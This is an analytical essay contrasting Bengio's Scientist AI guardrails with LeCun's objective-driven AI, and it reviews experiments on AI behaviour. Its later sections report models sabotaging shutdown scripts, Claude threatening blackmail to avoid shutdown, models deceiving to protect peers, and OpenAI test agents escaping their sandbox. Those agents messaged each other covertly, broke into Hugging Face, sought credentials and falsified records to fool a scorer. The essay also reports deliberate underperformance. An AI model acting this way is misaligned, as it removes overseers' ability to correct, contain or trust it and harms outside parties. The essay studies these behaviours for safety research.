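P(H | a, D) = Σᵢ P(H | a, Tᵢ) × P(Tᵢ | D), where P(Tᵢ | D) is proportional to P(D | Tᵢ) × P(Tᵢ).

Suppose the coffee robot proposes to walk across a blanket in the hall, and the blanket has a bump in it. One theory is that nothing is underneath. Another is that the dog is asleep there. The dog theory takes four more bits to state, so it starts with a sixteenth of the weight of the first. But a bump like this would appear 80 per cent of the time with a dog underneath, and only 20 per cent of the time without one.

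| Theory | Starting weight | Chance of such a bump | Weight after seeing the bump | Chance of harm if the robot walks across | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing underneath | 16/17 | 20% | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Dog underneath | 1/17 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 10% |

The estimated risk is about 10 per cent. If the household's limit is 1 per cent, a Scientist AI acting as a guardrail blocks the plan, and the robot has to propose another, such as walking round the blanket. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would have put the risk at 0.1 per cent and let the robot tread on the dog. Bengio and colleagues consider this a common fault of ordinary training, which does not reward a system for considering a second explanation when the first fits the data equally well.

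The guardrail can treat an ambiguous rule in the same way. In his 2024 essay, Bengio worried about machines that search for loopholes, such as a robot that is told not to touch or threaten anyone and clears the hall by setting off a fire alarm. Suppose the guardrail gives 60 per cent of the weight to a literal reading of the rule, which allows the alarm, and 40 per cent to a reading that also forbids frightening people. It then estimates a 40 per cent chance that the plan breaks the rule, and blocks the plan.

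In LeCun's design, engineers write at least some of the guardrails as code. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a mathematical formula for harm is "essentially impossible" to write where people and society are involved, so his guardrail would instead work from descriptions in ordinary language. The designer would not have to think of the fire alarm beforehand, but the guardrail could fail to give enough weight to the interpretation people intended.

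### Where to set the limit

On a Davos panel in January 2026, the moderator said that somebody still has to choose the threshold. Bengio agreed, and said that "society, not AIs" should decide, as it does for nuclear plants. He thought the threshold should depend on how severe the harm would be. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) has the transcript.

A fixed limit works badly when doing nothing is also dangerous. If the robot is carrying medicine, setting off might reduce its owner's chance of harm to 4 per cent, from 5 per cent if it stays in the kitchen. A 1 per cent limit would still block the delivery. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each action with abstaining. Its guardrail withholds an output only if it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor. Delivering the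 medicine lowers the odds, so the guardrail allows it. By contrast, if standing still carries a 0.1 per cent risk, walking across the blanket multiplies the odds of harm by about 112.

An average can also be too optimistic, because the true theory may have little weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), which Bengio co-wrote, derives more cautious limits on the risk. To calculate the simplest limit, the guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the harm it predicts and takes the largest result. It then divides this by the true theory's starting weight times the chance of a wrong limit that the designer will accept.

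Nobody knows which theory is true, so a careful designer would use the smaller starting weight, 1/17. The designer might also accept a 5 per cent chance of error. Suppose walking round the blanket has a 0.1 per cent risk under both theories. Dividing the largest product, 0.8 × 0.001, by 0.05 × 1/17 gives a limit of 27 per cent, so the guardrail blocks this plan too. The example shows how a guarantee can make a guardrail useless, although the paper also has a tighter bound. The guarantee also assumes that the true theory is among those the machine considers.

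Real cases would be more like one in *AI Safety* (2026), where an agent proposes to install a software patch. *AI Safety* supports using Scientist AI to anticipate the risk, but recommends adding independent verification and operational controls around it.

### What people say and what is true

A predictor trained to imitate people would repeat their mistakes and lies. LawZero therefore wants to label almost all of the training text as *communication acts*, records that somebody made a claim. It would use different wording for statements about the world itself, such as proven theorems, measurements and hypotheses.

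If a guest says the dog is in the garden, a language model learns what such guests say, while Scientist AI would have to explain why the guest said it. One possible explanation is always that the claim is true, and others might be that the guest is mistaken or lying. Bengio's own example is people who say the Earth is flat. Even if many people say so, the best explanation can still be that they belong to a group with a false belief.

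Bengio and colleagues state what the labelling step must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it. They also assume, as a premise to be tested, that facts will usually explain the data better than anything else can. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold what it knows but would not lie. The 2026 paper is more cautious, because a network could hold beliefs that it cannot put into words.

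*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different objection, that a system cannot work out what causes what without acting or making causal assumptions. Suppose the robot slows down only in a crowded hall, and its records show spills on 5 per cent of slow trips and 1 per cent of fast ones. A guardrail that treated slowing down as the cause of the spills would make the robot speed up in a crowd. The objection is right about records of this kind, but it is weaker against a system whose data include the results of other people's experiments. Bengio's plan also has the machine suggest new experiments for humans to run. Until they run them, a good average should leave the guardrail uncertain about the effect of slowing down.

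### The exchange in February

LeCun and Bengio both spoke at the research symposium of the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. According to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a summary of the event, Bengio presented Scientist AI as a system without goals or intentions. He compared it to the laws of physics, whose predictions do not depend on their consequences, and said people would decide how to use its predictions. LeCun gave the closing talk, on world models.

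LeCun then wrote a post against Bengio's proposal. The original has not been found, but *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* contains a copy, in which he rejects "the whole premise", including the idealised scientist as a model for AI. "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective," he wrote. He agreed with Bengio that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, but for the opposite reason. He thought they were unsafe because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans" who wrote their training text. He recommended his own objective-driven design.

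Bengio's reply is also available only secondhand. He wrote that he opposed implicit, uncontrolled goals, and that engineers could build an agent on top of a non-agentic predictor. Balázs Kégl, a machine-learning researcher, made the same distinction between explicit goals, which people give a system, and implicit goals, which it picks up in training. Bengio endorsed it. The copies call for some caution, since one misstates LeCun's employer.

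Bengio's position is better documented from April, when he explained it at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours (recorded on 16 April, according to the host, Wiblin). Bengio admitted that the way he had been communicating the idea "could have been better". He had concentrated on predictors without goals, while people were demanding agents. LeCun had therefore attacked an impression that Bengio had helped create.

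Bengio's emphasis had also changed. The 2025 paper warned that Scientist AI might go wrong if a user turned it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and then doing it. But the paper also suggested that an agent made from Scientist AI, with its guardrails, might be a good starting point for safer agents. By April 2026 Bengio was describing such an agent as the next step in his research programme.

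### Two meanings of "goal"

LeCun is right that every trained system has an objective, if "objective" means the quantity that training adjusts the system to improve. Bengio uses the narrower definition in the 2025 paper, where a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program fits this definition because it prefers winning to losing, but a program trained to forecast the weather accurately does not, because it has no preference between sunshine and rain.

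| System | What training improves | Preference about the world, on Bengio's account |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecaster | Accuracy of forecasts | None |
| Chatbot tuned with human feedback | Imitation of text, then reward | Yes, partly implicit |
| Scientist AI's predictor | Fit to the data, with short theories | None, if the design works |
| Agent built on that predictor | Prediction and choice of actions | Yes, explicit |
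| LeCun's planning machine | World model, critic and habits | Yes, explicit |

Under the narrower meaning of "objective", LeCun's claim that nothing useful works without one is true of machines that act but false of forecasters. A weather forecast is useful because the person who reads it has a goal, such as staying dry. LeCun's own design includes a forecaster, the world model, and puts preferences in a separate cost module.

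The agent Bengio described in April works much like LeCun's machine. Its predictor estimates how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. The agent then takes the action most likely to succeed among those with acceptable risk. LeCun's machine takes the plan with the lowest task cost among those that satisfy its guardrails. The two designs differ in how they learn about the world and recognise harm, but both add an explicit goal and a safety check to a predictor. Much of the February argument was therefore about the meaning of the word "goal".

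A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought the paper's distinction between predictors and agents was too weak. A program that rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as somebody labels its output as moves, without any change to the program. This is a good reason not to rely on a predictor staying harmless once other people have it. But the person who adds the label can see which goal they have added, and Bengio's case depends on the predictor having no other, hidden goal.

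### Can accuracy become a goal?

A stronger version of LeCun's objection is that a system trained to predict well might develop the goal of making its predictions come true. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a system trying to maximise its long-term accuracy might make the world more predictable.

Suppose developers have two versions of a predictor that do equally well on old data. When asked whether the hall will be crowded, the first version tends to give answers that worry the owner, who then sends the guests home. The hall is easy to predict because it is then empty every evening. If the developers keep whichever version forecasts better after release, they will choose the first and unintentionally select it for its influence on the household.

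Bengio and colleagues require training to be *consequence-invariant*, which means developers may not reward, rank or choose predictors by what happens after people see the predictions. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, but it can still predict the effects of its own answers. When developers train a later version, they may include what happened as ordinary records in its data.

This removes the most obvious incentive to meddle, and is a better answer than insisting that a predictor has no goals. But the rule may be hard to keep for long. A company that drops designs whose answers disappoint customers is choosing designs by their consequences, even if no single training run breaks the rule. Bengio himself argued in 2023 that competition would select for more independent systems in roughly this way.

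The 2026 paper also argues that a dangerous predictor is unlikely to arise by accident. To help a harmful plan past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in many answers that fit together, and training does not reward this. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R × C. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

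Those figures are only illustrative. The paper gives reasons to expect both numbers to be small but does not measure either in a working system. It also leaves out mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, a predictor that has never learned that dogs sleep under blankets will mistakenly approve the robot's plan.

### Do language models have goals?

This part of the dispute is about a factual question, whether language models have goals. LeCun wrote in February that they have no objectives. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that they have implicit goals, and that both main stages of training produce these goals. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate human writing, and he thinks it picks up human drives such as self-preservation. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards the model for results, and he expects this to produce instrumental subgoals.

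Bengio had given the first stage less weight in 2025, when he and his colleagues wrote that a model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed but that later tuning usually makes it so. Even then, they warned that imitation could carry over human flaws. In April 2026 he pointed to "peer preservation", in which AI systems disobey instructions to protect others from shutdown. He found this hard to explain as a way of earning reward, but thought it was a very human thing to do. Bengio's emphasis on imitation surprised Wiblin, because companies put so much effort into training models to be agents with explicit goals.

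LeCun and Bengio both think language models are unsafe partly because they copy people. Their main disagreement about this imitation is whether to call what the models copy a goal. LeCun's description leaves out the second stage of training, in which companies train the models to achieve results, so "no objectives" can't be literally true of their training. He may mean, correctly, that nothing in the finished model forces it to pursue a stated goal or obey a guardrail.

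Researchers can test whether a finished model steers towards an outcome. If a model resists shutdown only because it is repeating a familiar kind of story, rewording the situation should often stop the resistance. If it has a goal that shutdown would frustrate, it should look for another way to stay on when someone blocks the first. Experimenters have begun to run such tests.

The answer also matters for LeCun's own proposal, a planner that learns from video. If unwanted goals come mostly from copying people, his planner should have fewer of them. If they come mostly from pursuing results, it is exposed to the same danger, because he wants it to pursue results.

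### What each left open

LeCun writes in his post that his machines must, by construction, fulfil their goals and obey their guardrails. He was equally confident at the summit, where he compared future AI systems to a staff who might be smarter than their manager and said, "They'll do our bidding" (Digital Watch, *Fireside Conversation*, 2026, transcript dated 19 February). But a machine can obey every guardrail it has and still damage something that nobody thought to protect. The post doesn't explain how designers would discover which guardrails were missing, or why a machine smarter than its manager would not find the gaps first.

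Bengio has given that problem more attention, but his solution is unfinished too. He told 80,000 Hours that no guardrail will ever be perfect, and that a separately trained agent could learn to find the actions its guardrail misjudges. He called a fully adversarial contest between them "hopeless". He would therefore train the agent and the guardrail together as one network that also estimates how reliable its own answers are. Suppose the risk limit is 1 per cent and two plans each have an estimated risk of 0.5 per cent. The network would accept a plan if it estimated that the true risk could be as high as 0.7 per cent, but reject one if it could be as high as 6 per cent. Training would also discourage the agent from seeking out plans whose risk the guardrail can't estimate reliably.

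This should help when the network gives some probability to being wrong. But one network can lack the same knowledge in both roles. If it hasn't learned that dogs sleep under blankets, it may propose walking across the blanket and also give a low probability of harm. Bengio said in April that he could reuse the predictor's mathematics to give the agent the same kind of guarantee. The July 2026 theory paper excludes from its scope the safety of agents built on the predictor, deliberate misuse, and inputs designed to trick the predictor.

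It is also unsettled how powerful the guardrail has to be. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that it must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. In April Bengio said it would need less computing power, because it specialises in predicting harm. This resembles LeCun's 2019 claim about specialised defenders and has the same weakness. Bengio agreed when Wiblin suggested that an AI could outwit a less intelligent guardrail.

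The full agent would need about as much computing power as the leading companies' models, which LawZero cannot afford. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. Bengio plans to start with a rough version, probably too crude for his proofs to apply, and offer it to companies to add to the monitors they already use. He hopes this would reduce the risk enough to give him time to build the full agent.

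## What has the behaviour of AI systems shown about their predictions?

LeCun and Bengio have both made testable predictions. Some are about what companies would build and when, and others are about how a machine with a goal would behave.

| Claim | Made by | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no AI system is autonomous | LeCun, 2019 | True then, false now |
| Existential threats have to be explicitly designed | LeCun, 2019 | Untested on that scale, but serious harm has needed no such design |
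| Autoregressive LLMs will disappear within five years | LeCun, June 2023 | Open until June 2028, with little sign of it so far |
| If people can't make AI safe, they won't build it | LeCun, June 2023 | Companies still build systems he calls unsafe; untested for superintelligence |
| Self-preservation is useful for almost any goal | Bengio, June 2023 | Some models resist a shutdown that interrupts their task, and usually stop when clearly told to |
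| Superhuman AI could come in just a few years | Bengio, June 2023 | Open; his range runs from 2028 to 2043 |

### What companies built

LeCun's 2019 description of AI as hardly ever autonomous is badly out of date. As late as June 2023, he told The Hub that it was hard enough to get the top AI system to run for an hour without crashing. Three years later, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents work on hacking exercises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of them ran for several days and devised their own strategies.

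LeCun's prediction that developers would replace autoregressive LLMs, which write text one piece at a time, has about 18 months left to come true. He expected the new systems to be easier to control and perhaps able to reason and plan. LLMs have since become much better at planning, so part of what he hoped for has happened without a replacement. In July 2026 he was still calling the LLM era a detour. He told an audience in Paris that Silicon Valley was stuck in "a trench that everybody is digging", according to French Tech Journal, because companies feared falling behind if they tried anything else. Meta's AI organisation had turned to catching up on LLMs in 2025, which was one of his reasons for leaving. If he is right that this fear is holding companies back, his deadline looks too early.

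The same fear of falling behind counts against LeCun's assurance that people won't build unsafe AI. He was talking mainly about future superintelligence, so nobody can test that assurance yet. But companies have since built agents from the kind of chatbot he called intrinsically unsafe. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported in September that AI labs could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside their test environments.

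Bengio's forecast is harder to disprove, because "could come in just a few years" remains true even if it doesn't happen. His range of 5 to 20 years, given with 95 per cent confidence, is more informative. If he split the remaining 5 per cent evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave superhuman AI about a 2.5 per cent chance of arriving before mid-2028. Neither man has said what test would settle the matter. LeCun acknowledged in July that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code, but said machines still can't do what a ten-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do". He was referring to physical tasks, and there are still no household robots. Someone who counts only intellectual work could therefore consider Bengio's forecast fulfilled years before LeCun would.

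### Maths problems instead of coffee

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, first reported the experiment closest to Russell's coffee errand. They have since extended it to 13 leading models. A model solves a series of maths problems, running a short command to get each new one. Partway through, it learns that the next use of the command will shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which it could do by sabotaging the shutdown script.

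Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the user instructed them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 explicitly to shut down even if this interfered with its task left the rate at 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when Grok 4 was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

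*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a 2025 Google DeepMind post by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes a similar test of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

| What Gemini learned | How often it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Its next request for a problem would shut it down | 7% |
| The same, after an advance instruction to comply | 84% |
| The same, after an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
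| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| It should shut down after handing in its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure makes Gemini look more resistant to shutdown than it was. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, and Gemini often only tried to save its work or submit its answers early. In some runs, however, it tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run. They concluded that the instructions were ambiguous, because Gemini had orders both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, with no indication of which mattered more.

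The results support two of LeCun's replies from 2019. He said the coffee robot's self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee, and every model in DeepMind's test shut down once it had handed in its answers. He also said a simple safeguard would prevent the behaviour, and one clear instruction prevented it in this test. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each clarified version.

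But an instruction in a prompt is weaker than the safeguard LeCun described, since nothing forces the model to give it the intended weight. The wording also mattered, as Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's version of the test. And 1,000 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, or about 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere.

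The results also fit Russell's argument fairly well, because it never required a survival instinct. One commenter on the DeepMind post made this point, arguing that the models worked out that a shutdown would interfere with their task, then allowed it because they gave more weight to following explicit instructions. A member of the DeepMind team replied that this was only "narrow" instrumental convergence, tied to one task and one set of facts, and gave no evidence of a general tendency to avoid shutdown. The commenter answered that the general tendency is the narrow reasoning repeated across many tasks. The two mostly agreed about what the models had done. Palisade's researchers also accept that the models were trying to finish their task, and that an overall wish to survive doesn't explain the results.

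Thorstad's example of his dog fits this pattern. On a walk, the dog picks up something disgusting and drops it when asked. It would prefer to eat it, but no one can predict from that preference what the dog will do once its owner has spoken. Russell's coffee robot had no competing preference, such as one for obeying its owner, because Russell made coffee its only goal.

Thorstad thinks the experiment gives little evidence about catastrophe. The models had no opportunity to do serious harm, it was one study of one task, and most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. He also points out that a catastrophe would interfere with many of the goals an agent might have, so an agent that resists shutdown to finish a maths test might not resist if doing so would cause a disaster. These are good reasons not to generalise from the 88 to 95 per cent, but they don't weaken the result as a check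 on the essay that began the debate. Zador and LeCun had traced self-preservation to evolution in that essay, and these models resisted being switched off without having evolved.

### Blackmail and talking apes

In Anthropic's best-known test, as Thorstad describes it, the company's Claude 4 model had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

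*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, compares this kind of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took it as evidence that she could combine words. Enthusiasm for this work faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

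Summerfield and colleagues think some AI researchers are making similar mistakes. In the blackmail test, Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the story put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. The result shows that Claude can produce blackmail, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary office. Summerfield and colleagues also object to calling a model's response to conflicting instructions a survival drive. Suppose a user tells a model to recommend one dessert and also tells it that another is better. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model wavered between them, but they consider this case formally equivalent to many of the shutdown tests.

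The dessert comparison is a strong objection to inferring from a maths test that a model values its own survival. It is weaker against Bengio's claim that staying on helps with other goals. A model that recommends the wrong dessert has not disabled anything to do so. The comparison also suggests a good experiment, in which researchers would give a model the same conflict about something harmless and see whether shutdown makes any difference. DeepMind's test partly did this by removing the conflict.

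Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being willing to hurt anyone. This is a fair warning against judging a model's character from one performance. But an actor knows that the scene is fictional. A model that treats a real office as a story, or writes a blackmail threat because its emails resemble a thriller, could still send the threat to a real supervisor.

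They ask for control conditions and a count of how often each behaviour occurs because they take the risk seriously.

### Protecting another model

In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz studied whether AI models would protect each other. According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception and manipulation to stop people from shutting down other AI systems, although nobody had told them to.

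This result fits poorly with every position in the 2019 thread. Russell's robot would have no reason to protect another robot unless doing so helped it fetch the coffee. Fortune (2026) reported that the models might be copying the way people protect loved ones and even strangers. The researchers also suggested a general reluctance to harm other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". Bengio preferred the first explanation.

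If he is right, a system can acquire something like a survival instinct by learning from creatures that evolved one. Zador and LeCun didn't consider that possibility in their essay. The summaries don't give the rates at which models protected each other, so the strength of the tendency is unclear. Summerfield's objections to invented scenarios also apply here.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

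The strongest evidence from outside fictional scenarios comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra, from the evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could redact non-public information.

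The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, as proof of success. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

Within hours, the AI systems had found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks. They then treated the automatic scorer as a risk, because it might read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did neither, so they could have just handed in the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, and aimed to find out more about it at Hugging Face.

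Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login credentials. Twenty-one mentioned helping other agents. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail. The classifications are based on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what produced their behaviour.

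Access to Hugging Face was an instrumental subgoal in the sense used since 2008, because the agents had no use for it except as a way to pass the test. The 66 agents that sought credentials or infrastructure also come close to fitting Omohundro's prediction that capable systems will acquire resources, since some had no specific use for what they took and took it only in case it helped.

Some agents deliberately risked their own runs to find out how the scorer worked, after others had urged them to "sacrifice" themselves or accept "permadeath". Many of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little left to protect. One wrote, "our own utility maybe already near zero". This is consistent with self-preservation being only a means to a goal, which loses its value when the goal is out of reach.

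But it doesn't explain why they helped. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and by giving up its run it can raise 300 other agents' chances by one percentage point each. It loses 0.02 expected passes, and the others gain three between them. An agent that counted only its own score, as Russell's robot counts only whether it fetches the coffee, would refuse. These agents often wrote of helping their "peers" or the "collective", so either they had learned to value the group's success or they were imitating people who do.

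### Did anyone design this?

In October, LeCun defended escaped agents by saying that they had done what people asked and that their sandboxes were badly made. He was right about the sandboxes, which let the agents communicate through a shared store of software packages that didn't keep their activity separate. His claim that the agents had done what people asked is true only of the original exercise. OpenAI had asked them to hack, but one agent noted that "the user only authorizes target server". Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised the attack as unintended, and found no case in which one decided it was part of the task.

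Nobody had explicitly designed the agents to attack Hugging Face. This undermines LeCun's reason for his claim about existential threats, which was that dangerous behaviour appears only if someone builds it in. It doesn't refute the claim itself, because the break-in was nowhere near an existential threat. His critics also can't treat the hacking exercise as typical, since it rewarded break-ins and probably made the agents more likely to attempt another.

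The incident also tested LeCun's expectation that people would correct bad behaviour when it emerged. On 4 July, before the attack, the agents' heavy use of the package store caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, dealt with the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the agents' messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the following evening new agents were leaving messages in the store again. OpenAI had corrected one fault quickly, as LeCun would have expected, but the agents needed only ordinary permissions to leave messages.

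Better sandboxes would presumably have helped. Axios reported that researchers doubted security controls alone would prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

Using AI to investigate AI helped only partly. The investigators had too many records to read, so they gave much of the work to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It missed some cases in which agents had falsified the record of their actions, which the investigators thought was mostly because the deception was so complicated. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that it accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity in the incident. It may therefore have been prone to miss the same things as the other models, though nothing suggests that it covered for them.

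The evidence for Bengio's broader warning about deception is mixed. The agents researched ways to tamper with their records, and about 7 per cent of the records contained falsified results, though the ones the investigators noticed were obvious small tests. Greenblatt added that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people; their usual target was the scorer.

### Protecting abilities and goals

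A machine that protects its goals would threaten LeCun's plan to correct faulty objectives more directly than one that resists being switched off. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives some early evidence of such goal protection. It describes tests from 2025 in which GPT-5 sometimes did badly on purpose so that its developers wouldn't remove abilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly affected how much it deceived people, so, much like Olds's stock-market example, these tests show what a model may do with a goal somebody gives it.

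*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports a later finding, noticed in records of routine Apollo tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. Although the tests didn't mention training or future models, the model occasionally considered how its present actions might shape later versions through training. For example, it reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely in future, and took this into account in deciding what to do.

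This resembles Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to keep its present goal. In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think that its developers shared the goals it was protecting, so they arguably would have wanted it to reason this way. The danger is that a model with a bad goal could reason in the same way, behave well during training to avoid correction, and pursue the goal afterwards. Højmark and Newman didn't report that GLM-5.3 had done this. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to think about how to earn a reward and what a test is really measuring. If so, the habit comes more from pursuing results than from imitating people.

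That habit also makes the tests harder to interpret. In 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini didn't comply despite an advance instruction, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. OpenAI found that by the end of one kind of reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about its tests could be so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. A model might therefore behave well only because it recognised a safety test, or badly because it mistook the test for a puzzle.

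### Two designs that nobody has tested this way

All these systems are language models, which LeCun and Bengio both consider unsafe, for different reasons. None of them is a planner with LeCun's guardrails or a predictor like Bengio's proposed Scientist AI. LeCun can therefore accept every result as a further argument for replacing language models, and Bengio can use the same results to argue for his proposal.

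If models learn peer preservation from human writing, LeCun's planner might avoid it. The search for the scorer looks more like the pursuit of a result. A planner tasked with passing ExploitGym would have the same reason to look for the scorer, and its guardrails would have to stop it. Someone might have written a guardrail against sending messages to other agents, but the agents at OpenAI communicated by creating folders in the package store and putting their messages in the folders' names. The guardrail would have had to recognise this as sending a message.

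If Scientist AI worked as planned, it would not pursue a score. But a company that wanted an AI to take a hacking test would use an agent, perhaps the one Bengio hopes to build on his predictor. The agent's guardrail would have to judge long sequences of small steps, such as creating a folder, which is almost always harmless. If an agent took 1,000 steps and each carried an independent 0.01 per cent risk of contributing to serious harm, every step would pass a 1 per cent limit, but the chance of harm over the whole run would be nearly 10 per cent. The guardrail would therefore have to estimate the risk of the whole plan, including what hundreds of other agents might do with the folder.
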